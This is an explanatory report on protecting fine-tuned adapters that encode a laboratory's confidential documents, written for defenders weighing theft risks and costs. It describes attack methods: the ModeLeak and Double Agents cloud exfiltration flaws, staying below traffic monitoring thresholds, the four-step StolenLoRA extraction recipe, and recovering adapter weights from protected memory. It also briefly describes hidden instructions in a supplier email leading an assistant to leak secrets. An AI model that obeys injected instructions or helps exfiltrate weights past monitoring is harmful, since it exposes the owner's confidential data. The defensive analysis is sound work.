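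*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including through extra, less secure copies of sensitive data. It sets out five security levels, each for a more capable class of attacker. Under the report's levels, weights stay on servers and off local devices from the second level up. They stay in a few central places from the third level up, and at most 20 people can make further copies. But developers at AI laboratories sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting model weights that the research organisation FAR.AI published.

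Old versions of an adapter need the same care as the current one. If the laboratory retrains an adapter to remove a document, backups made before the retraining still contain the version trained on that document.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the AI company expects thieves to get in. They might infect an employee's laptop, tamper with a supplier's software, break into an office, exploit badly configured cloud services, or gain wider permissions from a limited account. These methods aren't specific to AI, and any of them could give a thief access to an adapter.

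*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a company keep any model trained on its most sensitive material inside the same security boundary as that material. The advice is for AI companies that want to protect their methods of building models, but it also suits a compartment, where it would remove some of the weaker copies. Following it would mean that the laboratory runs the electrolyte adapter only on machines that would also be allowed to hold the electrolyte notebooks.

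### Adapter files copied from a cloud platform

Researchers have shown that adapters can be taken out of a commercial platform in a way its operator did not intend. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *ModeLeak* in November 2024. It described two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models.

The first flaw was in the platform's training jobs, which ran under an automatic identity with far more permissions than they needed. Someone allowed only to start these jobs could use that identity to read and export the files and data tables in the customer's project. If the laboratory had kept its notebooks there for training, the thief could have taken them directly, without needing the adapter.

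The second flaw involved deployed models. The researchers added malicious code to an ordinary model and deployed it in their own test project, as a data scientist might unknowingly do with a model from a public website. The code ran under an identity with read-only access, which let it copy the other deployed models in the project. It could also access the storage where the platform kept its working copies, including the adapter files of fine-tuned language models.

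Google's control panel had greyed out the export button for those language models, but the serving identity could still read the models' files. An organisation that wants to know who can take its adapters should therefore check permissions on the storage itself, including those granted to programs.

Unit 42 showed that the files could be copied, and matched some of the copied models to entries in the project's registry. It also claimed that the adapters' weights are highly sensitive data and that a thief could expose information from them. It did not recover any training data to test this claim, but the extraction experiments on other adapters make it plausible. The Hacker News reported that Google had addressed both flaws.

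Unit 42 later described a similar weakness in another part of the platform in *Double Agents*, an article about AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks and call other software. The researchers deployed a malicious agent and obtained the credentials of the identity it was automatically given. By default, that identity could read all the file storage in the customer's project. The article does not mention adapters, but an adapter in that storage would have been readable too.

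Google changed how developers deploy such agents and revised its documentation to explain which identities the platform uses. It also recommends that customers replace the default identity with their own, limited to the permissions the agent needs. A laboratory that accepts the default settings may give an agent that searches a catalogue access to every adapter in the project.

In all three cases, the attacker started with something the customer had allowed to run, such as a training job, a model or an agent. It would help to check outside models and agents before deployment, and to keep each compartment's adapter in its own cloud project so that a program in one project cannot read another's files.

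### Limits on outgoing data

AI companies have begun to use the size of their models as a defence. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had introduced preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. Because the weights are very large, these limits make them slow to copy out, which gives security staff time to notice the traffic and block it. Anthropic expected to tighten the limits until removing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken deep into its systems.

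RAND suggests that researchers could run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, as long as the server's output stays below 1 percent of the weights' size per year. For example, the connection could let out at most 400 KB per hour, or each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 GB per month.

These figures assume weights of around a terabyte or more. The following table compares transfer times at RAND's 400 KB per hour and at 1 MB per second, a modest speed for an ordinary office connection:

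| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 MB per second | At 400 KB per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 project memos, as plain text | 18 MB | 18 seconds | 45 hours |
| The electrolyte adapter | 84 MB | 84 seconds | 9 days |
| The 7-billion-parameter base model | 14.5 GB | 4 hours | 4 years |
| A very large model | 1 TB | 12 days | 285 years |

Without a limit, the adapter's smaller size hardly matters, because a thief who gets in on a Friday evening can copy either the adapter or its base model before Monday. Very large collections can also leak if nobody is monitoring them. RAND cites a 2023 report that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. Under the strict limit, size matters a great deal, because a defender has years to notice someone taking the base model but only nine days to notice someone taking the adapter. The researcher's monthly quota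 of 1 GB would cover eleven such adapters.

The thief may not need all 84 MB. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will round each weight to 4 bits, because models still work fairly well at that precision. This would reduce the adapter to 21 MB and the transfer time to a little over two days. Exact secrets such as passwords might survive the rounding less well than general skills do, so the smaller copy may not be as good.

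#### Why a tighter limit is hard to set

If the limit were based on the adapter instead of the large model, one percent of 84 MB would allow 840 KB per year, or 2.3 KB per day. That is about 380 words per day shared among everyone who uses the server, which is less than a single long answer.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes compressing a server's answers so that more of them fit under a tight output limit. Text compresses much better than weights do, so the limit can still leave a thief little room to send out weights. If the laboratory could compress answers to 7 percent of their size, as the best language-model compression does with research papers, 2.3 KB would hold about 5,500 words. That is still far too little for a busy laboratory, where a hundred people who each ask 20 questions a day and get 500-word answers would need a million words a day.

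RAND warned that limits on outgoing data may stop working if much smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities. Adapters are not dangerous in that sense, but the same warning applies to them because they put valuable information into a small file.

The methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want to protect can fit into a few sentences, so those methods lack the "size defense" of model weights and can leak through a phone call or a glimpse of a screen. An adapter's size falls between the two. Nobody can memorise 84 MB or read it aloud, but it fits on any USB stick, and a thief can send it over connections that would be too slow for a large model.

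Monitoring can still catch a thief who sends the adapter out all at once. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that a server that only answers questions behaves predictably. The laboratory's server normally produces a million words a day, or about 6 MB, so the 84 MB adapter equals two weeks of output, and sending it in 84 seconds should set off an alarm. A thief who sent 1 MB a day for twelve weeks would raise the daily total by only 17 percent, which the laboratory could easily mistake for a busy period.

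We can therefore infer little about the safety of adapters from limits designed for terabyte-sized models. Those limits are also still in development, even for large models. Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and left sophisticated insiders and state attackers outside the scope of its protections. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for protecting against top-priority state operations, only in May 2026.

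#### The documents are smaller than the adapter

The electrolyte project's 300 memos take up 18 MB as plain text, about a fifth of the adapter's size, and ordinary compression would shrink them further. A thief who can reach both would do better to take the memos, because they contain every figure exactly as the chemists wrote it. An adapter may have stored some facts badly and others not at all, and the thief has to think of the right questions to get facts out of it.

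An adapter's small size matters more if a project's records are mostly scanned pages, photographs or raw instrument data. These can run to hundreds of gigabytes and are hard to move, while an adapter trained on the text in them would be a small summary of the collection. A thief may also find the adapter on a machine that never held the documents. For a project made up mainly of written text, the adapter's size is less of a danger than the fact that it is stored in more places than the notebooks and under weaker protection.

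### Encryption and protected hardware

A small file also helps the defender. A modern processor can decrypt 84 MB in well under a second, so the laboratory can keep the adapter encrypted everywhere except on the serving machine. When a member of the electrolyte project asks a question, the server decrypts the adapter, loads it and removes it after a few idle minutes. With a merged variant, the server would have to move 14.5 GB each time.

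Encryption protects the adapter only if the thief cannot also get the key. Cloud storage services commonly encrypt files on their disks but decrypt them automatically for any identity that has permission to read them. This encryption would not have stopped the copying in *ModeLeak*, because the malicious model had permission to read the files. The laboratory would need to encrypt the electrolyte adapter with a separate key and release that key only to the serving program, after checking the user's credentials.

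Separate keys would also help with backups. If the laboratory encrypts every copy of an adapter with one key and later destroys that key, all the copies become unreadable, including any that staff have forgotten about. This works only if nobody has saved an unencrypted copy.

The thief may then go after the key, which is far smaller than the adapter. A common type of key is 32 bytes long. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that side channels, such as a computer's radio emissions, are impractical for stealing a large model's weights but more feasible for stealing keys, because keys are so small. Among other measures, they recommend splitting the most important keys among several parties so that none can decrypt anything alone.

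The adapter also has to be decrypted while the model uses it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend clearing secrets from memory after use and switching off hibernation, which writes the contents of memory to disk. They also recommend encrypting the disk space that a computer uses as overflow memory. These steps stop a decrypted adapter from ending up on a disk by accident.

Loading the adapter only while it is in use protects against some thieves better than others. If the project uses its assistant for a total of two and a half hours a day, the decrypted weights are in memory about a tenth of the time. Someone who steals the server overnight or copies its disks gets only the encrypted file, but an intruder who stays on the machine can wait for the next question and copy the weights then.

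#### Why the adapter cannot be protected alone

Confidential computing guards against an intruder on the machine. The processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it, and a key service releases the decryption key only after checking that the approved software is running. RAND includes confidential computing, "when available", at the fourth and fifth of its five security levels, along with hardware-enforced limits on output.

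Since the adapter is so small, an operator might want to put only the adapter into protected memory and run the base model outside as usual. This would fail against somebody who controls the rest of the machine. For each weight matrix that the adapter changes, the protected part would have to receive the model's internal state x and send back the adapter's contribution:

y = (a/r)BAx

The intruder sees both x and y. Because y depends linearly on x, an intruder who sees 4,096 sufficiently different inputs, each with 4,096 numbers, can work out the whole product (a/r)BA, apart from rounding errors. Each token that the model processes supplies one input, so a text of about 3,000 words could be enough. The one matrix in each layer whose inputs have 14,336 numbers would require about 11,000 words.

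The protected memory must therefore also hold the base model's calculation, which takes 14.5 GB plus working space instead of 84 MB. The adapter's small size makes it easy to encrypt in storage and quick to load, but barely reduces the overhead of protection while the model is running. That overhead also depends on the processor, the model and the number of users, so the laboratory should time its own questions on the same server with the protection on and off before deciding.

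### Copying an adapter by asking questions

A thief may not need to touch the file at all. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries to a model and trains a copy on its answers. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, tested this on adapters for image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories such as bird species or types of room. Their attacker knows the names of the categories but has none of the training pictures. The attack has four steps:

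1. Ask a language model to write varied descriptions of pictures for each category.
2. Turn the descriptions into pictures with an image generator.
3. Send up to 10,000 of the pictures to the target and record its answers.
4. Train a new rank-4 adapter on a public base model, using the pictures and the answers.

A more selective version uses fewer queries. If the copy assigns a picture to the intended category with at least 95 percent confidence, the attacker accepts that label without querying the target. The attacker queries the target on the pictures where the copy's confidence is lowest.

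Wang and colleagues measured success as the copy's accuracy divided by the target's. These are the results for the selective version, next to the best of four earlier attacks with the same number of queries:

| Pictures | Same base model | Best earlier attack | Different base model | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 83% | 82% | 57% | 20% |
| Everyday objects | 95% | 92% | 69% | 51% |
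| Rooms | 97% | 95% | 76% | 65% |
| Food | 88% | 91% | 49% | 45% |
| Flowers | 89% | 82% | 62% | 49% |

The paper's headline figure of 96.6 percent comes from the test on rooms, where the attacker used the same base model as the target. When the attacker had to use a different base model, the best result was 76 percent. Keeping the base model secret therefore makes this kind of copying harder, as it does with theft of the file.

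With the same base model, older attacks did almost as well on most of the pictures, and better on those of food. The experiments also did not include fully fine-tuned targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that adapters are easier to copy because they are compact, but these results cannot show whether that is true.

Hiding the probabilities gave limited protection. When the target returned only its chosen category, the accuracy of a copy of the bird classifier fell from 75 to 67 percent. That test used the simpler version of the attack and the same base model.

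Wang and colleagues also tried a defence in which the owner trains two adapters to be accurate but to disagree as much as possible in their probabilities, then picks one at random for each query. On the birds, with the same base model, the accuracy of one older attack fell from 71 to 21 percent, but the selective version of StolenLoRA lost only about 10 percentage points.

The attack copies what a classifier does without recovering any of its training pictures. This is less reassuring for a text adapter. A classifier's list of bird names reveals nothing about the photographs it was trained on, but the electrolyte adapter's answers contain the project's findings. A thief could read the findings in those answers, and a copy trained on the answers would learn them too.

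At 500 words per answer, ten thousand queries would produce 5 million words, more than the 3 million in the project's memos. A chemist who asks 20 questions a day would need 500 working days to send that many. RAND recommends limiting how fast one set of credentials can query a model, and watching for unusual numbers of queries from any one user and from all users combined. A limit of 100 questions a day would force a thief with one stolen login to spend more than three months on the attack, but it would not stop a thief who needs only one answer.

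## Does splitting secrets into adapters raise or lower the loss from one theft?

Splitting secrets among separate adapters lowers the loss from any one theft, because the thief gets one compartment instead of all of them, but it also gives thieves more files to target. If each secret keeps its value on its own, the expected yearly loss falls only if the separate adapters are harder to steal on average than one combined adapter. This average should give more weight to the more valuable adapters. If the secrets are worth more together than apart, splitting can lower the expected loss even when the adapters are no harder to steal. Extra adapters for people with several access rights can raise the expected loss, because they copy the same secrets into more files.

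### What a thief gets from one adapter

Suppose the laboratory has grown from three projects to ten. If it trains one adapter on everything, anyone who copies that file can query it about all ten. If it trains ten adapters, someone who copies the sensor adapter can't use it to learn what is in the electrolyte notebooks, however good the attack, because those notebooks never influenced its weights.

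Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested this containment with three adapters on Llama 3.2 1B, trained on court cases, Yelp reviews and Enron emails. Their attacker had a text with a person's name missing and a list of possible names, and chose the name that made the text most probable. The attacker was right this often:

| Texts under attack | With the adapter for those texts | With the other two adapters |
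|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 29.4% | 7.7% and 10.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 28.9% | 6.7% and 6.9% |
| Enron emails | 40.6% | 3.9% and 8.0% |

An adapter trained on all three collections with the personal details removed scored between 5 and 12 percent. The wrong adapters scored about the same, so their remaining success probably came from clues in the texts. The attacker in this test only sent queries, but a thief with a copied file would run the same weights.

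However, a thief who wants one particular project may get more from a separate adapter than from a combined one. The file's name may identify the project, and the adapter contains nothing unrelated. A separate adapter also has more room for each document. A combined adapter for ten projects with 300 memos each would have to hold 3,000 memos, more than the roughly 2,500 that a rank-16 adapter can hold by the earlier estimate. The electrolyte project's 300 memos would fill only about an eighth of a separate adapter.

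Results from Jayaraman and colleagues support this. They trained adapters of the same rank on single domains and on all domains together, then measured how much higher the loss was on new texts than on training texts. A larger gap makes membership attacks easier. The gap was larger for the separate adapters in nine of ten comparisons. With Llama 3.1 8B on medical articles, for example, it was 0.36 for the separate adapters and 0.07 for the combined one.

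The extraction test by Shi and colleagues recovered more than twice as many documents from the model trained only on mathematics as from the combined model, which supports the same conclusion. This evidence is weaker because their modules work differently from adapters.

### A simple model of yearly losses

To compare the two arrangements, let vᵢ be what the laboratory would lose if a thief got the secrets in compartment i, and let V be the total for all compartments. In any year there is a probability q that one break-in takes everything. If that doesn't happen, a thief takes adapter i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. A single combined adapter would instead have one probability of theft, p. The expected losses are then

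One combined adapter: qV + (1 − q)pV

Separate adapters: qV + (1 − q)(p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ)

The table applies this to ten compartments worth $1 million each. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of real theft rates.

| Arrangement | Break-in that takes everything (q) | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing something | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined adapter, 2% | 0 | $200,000 | 2% | 2% |
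| Ten adapters, 2% each | 0 | $200,000 | 18% | Practically zero |
| One combined adapter, 2% | 1% | $298,000 | 3% | 3% |
| Ten adapters, 2% each | 1% | $298,000 | 19% | 1% |
| Ten adapters, 1.1% each | 1% | $209,000 | 11% | 1% |

When q is zero, the expected loss is the same either way, because ten 2 percent chances of losing $1 million cost as much on average as one 2 percent chance of losing $10 million. With the combined adapter, the laboratory would suffer a theft about once in 50 years and lose all ten projects, but with separate adapters it would suffer one every five or six years and nearly always lose a single project. The chance of losing five or more separate adapters in the same year is below one in a million.

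A laboratory that could survive losing one project but not all ten should prefer separate adapters, even if the expected loss is the same. A laboratory whose customers would leave after any theft might prefer to guard a single file.

The chance of losing everything is tiny only if the thefts are independent. In *ModeLeak*, one malicious model could reach many adapters in the same cloud project, so a thief may get all ten files if they are stored in one place under one set of permissions. A 1 percent chance of such a joint theft (q) raises the chance of losing all ten projects from practically zero to 1 percent. Storing the adapters in separate cloud projects, with separate keys, would lower q.

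#### When splitting lowers the expected loss

Subtracting one formula from the other shows that splitting lowers the expected loss only if the value-weighted average of the pᵢ is below p. The size of q affects how much loss the laboratory can avoid, but not which arrangement is better.

One way to lower pᵢ is to give fewer people access to each adapter. Suppose half of the combined adapter's 2 percent risk comes from its users, through stolen logins or dishonest staff, and each project has a tenth of those users. Each separate adapter then has a risk of 1 percent from other causes and 0.1 percent from users. The expected loss is 30 percent lower, as the last row of the table shows. Even if no adapter were ever stolen individually, break-ins that take all of them would still cause an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

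Splitting can also raise pᵢ, because ten adapters need ten sets of permissions and staff may leave old copies in more places. If pᵢ rose to 3 percent for each adapter, the expected loss would be $397,000.

The model also assumes that a thief recovers the same share of a project's secrets from either kind of adapter. If a thief recovered half of each project's value from a combined adapter and 80 percent from a separate one, the expected loss would be $149,000 for the combined adapter and $167,000 for the separate ones, even with the lower risk of 1.1 percent. The real shares are unknown, but a laboratory can narrow the difference by training with fewer passes over the data, higher dropout or a lower rank.

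### Secrets of unequal value

The ten equal projects are a simplification. Real secrets can depend on one another, overlap or differ greatly in value, and each of these changes the result.

Some secrets are worth more together, because a competitor might need the electrolyte recipe, the catalyst and the production method to copy a product. Suppose half of the $10 million depends on having all ten projects, and each adapter alone is worth $500,000. With q at 1 percent and each adapter at 2 percent, splitting cuts the expected loss from $298,000 to about $199,000, even though no adapter is harder to steal. The advantage shrinks if a thief can collect the files over several years.

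Splitting raises the risk of theft for a secret that appears in several compartments. If all ten projects have a document that gives the company's product launch date, all ten adapters may store it. If each adapter has an independent 2 percent chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets at least one adapter trained on that date rises from 2 percent with one adapter to 18 percent with ten. The laboratory should leave such documents out of the training data or put them in one compartment of their own.

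One project may also carry most of the value. If the electrolyte project is worth $9.1 million and the other nine are worth $100,000 each, splitting hardly limits the damage, since a single theft can still cost the laboratory 91 percent of the total. But splitting does let the laboratory apply stricter rules to the electrolyte adapter alone. If they cut that adapter's risk to 0.5 percent while the others stay at 2 percent, the expected loss falls from $298,000 to $163,000. With a combined adapter, the laboratory would have to apply the same rules to a file that all ten projects use every day.

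A thief who knows which file to take removes some of the benefit of splitting. If a thief has time to copy only one adapter, a random choice would cost the laboratory $1 million on average, but the most valuable adapter would cost it $9.1 million. A file name like "electrolyte-final" makes that adapter easy to find. Meaningless file names would slow down a hurried thief, but one who can also run the base model could load each adapter and ask it a few questions to find out what it contains.

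These figures also assume that the thief can use a stolen adapter immediately, as with a public base model. If the base model is secret, an adapter on its own is worth much less. In the example with equal projects, the expected loss would fall to around $100,000 for both arrangements, almost all of it from break-ins that also take the base model. But a later leak of the base model would expose every adapter already stolen.

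### People with several access rights

Separate adapters work best when each person belongs to one compartment. A director who oversees the electrolyte and catalyst projects needs answers that draw on both. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three ways to provide them:

- Activate switches on both adapters and averages their effects while the model runs.
- Merge combines the weights of both adapters into a new one beforehand, using singular value decomposition.
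- Union trains a new adapter on the data of both domains.

The comparison of Union, Activate and Merge again uses the gap in accuracy between the right adapters and those for other domains. On SimpleQA with Llama 3.1 8B and two domains, the gap was 0.59 for Union, 0.20 for Activate and 0.18 for Merge. Activate broke down beyond two domains because the adapters interfered with each other, and Merge also got worse as the number of domains grew.

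Union gives the best answers but greatly raises the expected loss from theft. It needs seven adapters for the three original projects: one for each project, one for each pair and one for all three together. Four of these are trained on the electrolyte data. If each file has an independent 2 percent chance of theft, the chance that a thief gets at least one of those four is 7.8 percent, up from 2 percent when only one adapter held the data. With three projects worth $1 million each, the expected loss rises from $60,000 to about $233,000. The laboratory has also recreated the combined adapter, so one theft can again expose all three projects.

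With n compartments, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, and each compartment's data appears in 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them. At one adapter per combination, ten projects would need 1,023 adapters, and 512 of them would be trained on the electrolyte data. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer, because most combinations have no users. The laboratory should train an adapter for a combination only if somebody holds access rights to it, and should delete the adapter when nobody does.

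Combining adapters only when a question arrives avoids the extra files. *AC-LoRA* describes a system that retrieves the adapters relevant to a question and merges their responses according to similarity scores. The routing needs no extra training. In the paper's tests, the system matched or exceeded the best existing methods for mixing adapters. The director's combination would then exist only while the server was answering, and the laboratory would still store one adapter per project.

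Better ways of merging weights have not solved the interference problem. *PermDoRA* compared ordinary averaging with a method that averages the direction and the size of each adapter's changes separately. Both methods had an accuracy on SimpleQA of about 0.5 percent with Llama and 1.2 percent with Mistral. These scores are so low that the test might have missed a real difference.

#### Two models that each hold many compartments

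Another reason to combine compartments is that some have too little data to train a useful adapter. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *DOMBA*, an earlier method from the group that developed SCP-Δr, trained a 117-million-parameter model on recipes and film reviews, treating each type of dish or each film as an access level. These are the perplexities on new texts from levels the user may see, where lower is better:

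| Training | Recipes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One model per access level | 27.9 | 54.2 |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 |
| One model trained on everything, with no access control | 15.6 | 41.6 |

Like SCP-Δr, DOMBA combines two models so that neither can reveal its secrets alone, but it divides the data between them by access level. For each access level, it also gives the model that lacked that level's data further training on it, so both models can supply facts that a user at that level is allowed to see. DOMBA performs almost as well as a model with no access control, while separate models do much worse. The base model was small and from 2018, so the gap between DOMBA and separate models might be narrower with a modern base model that already contains more knowledge of the subject.

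DOMBA limits what users can learn by asking questions, but it would be a poor choice for limiting the loss from a theft. With ten projects split evenly, the laboratory would need the two original adapters and ten further-trained versions. If it stored all twelve as complete adapters, each project's data would have influenced seven of them. As with SCP-Δr, a thief could load one file without the one it is meant to be paired with.

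#### Choosing documents and users together

Access lists in real organisations rarely divide people and documents as neatly as the laboratory's projects do. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, sets a strict rule that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may open every document in its training data. It is hard to choose a group of documents and a group of people that satisfy this rule and still make the adapter useful to many people.

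Suppose all 20 people on the electrolyte project can open 200 of its memos, but only eight senior chemists can open the other 100. The laboratory could train an adapter on 200 memos for 20 people or on 300 memos for eight. For each distinct access list, Microsoft's method finds all the documents that everyone on the list can open, then adds anyone else who can open them all. It chooses the group with the largest product of people and documents. That product is 20 × 200 = 4,000 for the whole project and 8 × 300 = 2,400 for the senior chemists, so the method chooses the adapter for all 20 people.

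That choice also keeps the 100 most restricted memos out of the adapter, so someone who steals the adapter can't recover them. The senior chemists would need another way to ask about those memos. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own documents.

### Does good separation mean high leakage?

An organisation that splits its secrets will want to check that the adapters really are separate. Jayaraman and colleagues call their access-control score the Domain Distinguishability Index. With one domain's adapter switched on, the auditor runs a membership attack on training records from that domain and from another, and calculates how well the scores separate the two groups, for example as an AUC. The index is the average over all ordered pairs of domains. These are the AUCs for Llama 3.1 8B with the Min-K%++ attack, where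 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Data | One adapter per domain | Two domains, Merge | Two domains, Union | One adapter for all domains, with the domain named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology, chemistry and security) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| RCV1 (news) | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
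| PubMedQA (medical articles) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

Jayaraman and colleagues take the high scores as evidence that access control works, and say they want to maximise distinguishability, which most privacy research tries to eliminate. *PermDoRA* uses the same index but treats any score above chance as a sign that separate adapters don't guarantee strong privacy. Its AUC was about 0.65 for single domains and 0.61 for merged ones. These scores were lower than Jayaraman and colleagues', possibly because its adapters had a lower rank and seem to have learned less.

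The index can be high even without the leakage that would help a thief, because it compares records from different domains, and differences in subject can raise the score. An ordinary membership test takes both groups of records from the same source. An electrolyte adapter might make every electrolyte paper more probable than any catalyst memo, even if it had not stored a single sentence from its training data. It would score close to 1, but a thief could not use the adapter to tell which electrolyte papers the laboratory had trained on.

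A low score can be just as misleading. The single adapter in the table's last column was trained on every domain, so both groups of records were in its training data. Its scores near 0.5 show only that naming a domain in the prompt did not separate the knowledge. If the adapter were stolen, the thief might still find training records from every domain in it.

The adapters in this study probably leaked individual records as well. On SimpleQA, the separate Llama adapters answered 55 percent of their training questions exactly right but only 2 percent of new questions, so they had clearly stored specific answers, not just the subject. The researchers used rank 64 and five passes over the data, so a lighter training run might have separated the domains with less memorization.

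Shaaban and Elmahallawy show that an organisation can verify separation without such a strong signal. Their system chose the correct adapter for every query in their tests, even though the membership signal was weak. A membership attack that tried to tell court records in the training data from new ones reached an AUC of only 0.69 against the adapter trained on the raw data, and 0.50 when the system switched to an adapter trained with differential privacy. These attacks were simple, and Marek and colleagues found that a stronger one still worked at a similar privacy budget.

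Putting secrets in separate adapters conflicts with limiting leakage mainly for the facts that make a compartment useful, because a thief who runs the electrolyte adapter gets the same answers as the chemists. The conflict doesn't arise for passwords, personal remarks or the exact wording of memos.

The laboratory should therefore test separation and leakage differently. To check separation, staff can ask each project's questions with every adapter and confirm that only that project's adapter improves the answers. To check leakage, they can run membership attacks on training memos and on similar memos from the same project that they left out of training. A good result would be a large gap between the right adapter and the others, and an attack AUC near 0.5, which is no better than chance.

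### Keeping the documents in a permissioned store

The laboratory could also keep its secrets out of the weights by using retrieval-augmented generation, in which the server searches a document store when a question arrives and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Jayaraman and colleagues point out that the search engine then has to enforce access control by returning only passages the user may see.

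| | One combined adapter | Separate adapters | Retrieval from a store |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief can take | One file with parts of every project | One file with parts of one project | Exact text of every document the thief can reach |
| A person with several access rights | Uses the same adapter as everyone else | Needs merging or extra adapters | Searches several collections |
| Someone loses access to one document | They must stop using the adapter, or the laboratory must retrain it | The same, but for one project | The laboratory changes the document's permissions |
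| New copies of the secrets | One adapter | At least one adapter per project | Usually a search index |

The documents exist in all three cases, so the risk of adapter theft adds to the risk of document theft. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that someone steals the electrolyte documents directly and an independent 1.1 percent chance that someone steals the adapter. The chance of at least one theft is about 3.1 percent. If the laboratory used retrieval with a public base model, there would be no adapter to steal.

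Retrieval also carries risks, because the search index may contain copies of the passages and the server needs some way to read them. If the server runs under an account that can open all ten projects' documents, a single break-in could expose exact text from all of them. Searching with the user's own permissions would limit this, but a thief with a stolen login could still get whatever its owner can read, probably more accurately than from an adapter.

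Bhatt and colleagues argue that checking the asker's access isn't enough. Suppose a chemist asks an assistant to draft a reply to a supplier. The chemist can open the electrolyte notebooks, but the supplier will read the reply. The supplier's email could also contain hidden instructions that lead the assistant to include confidential facts, and the chemist might not notice them in the draft. Filters catch such attempts only some of the time.

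Their solution is to check the permissions of everyone involved. The assistant may retrieve only passages that both the chemist and the supplier can open, unless the chemist explicitly agrees to share something else. If the chemist copies in a colleague, that colleague's permissions count too. Likewise, the server may use an adapter only if every participant is allowed to see all of its training data. Otherwise, it must use a public model.

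This rule is easier to apply to retrieval than to adapters. If the supplier can open 20 of the project's memos, the server can search only those 20. It can't restrict the electrolyte adapter to 20 memos, so it would have to switch the adapter off. The rule also doesn't stop a thief from copying an adapter file.

Retrieval may not fully replace fine-tuning. Bhatt and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning taught a model a field's knowledge more effectively, and note that fine-tuning also shortens prompts, making answers cheaper. Segal and colleagues say that retrieval alone may not teach a model an organisation's terminology or writing style. Both groups regard the two methods as complementary, but neither measured how much an adapter would improve a system that already has good retrieval.

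The laboratory could therefore train an adapter on less sensitive material, such as published papers, standard procedures and old reports, and keep the unpublished measurements in the document store. The adapter would learn the terminology and the usual form of a report, and the server would retrieve the additive's concentration when an authorised chemist asked for it. A thief who copied the adapter would also have to break into the document store to get the concentration.
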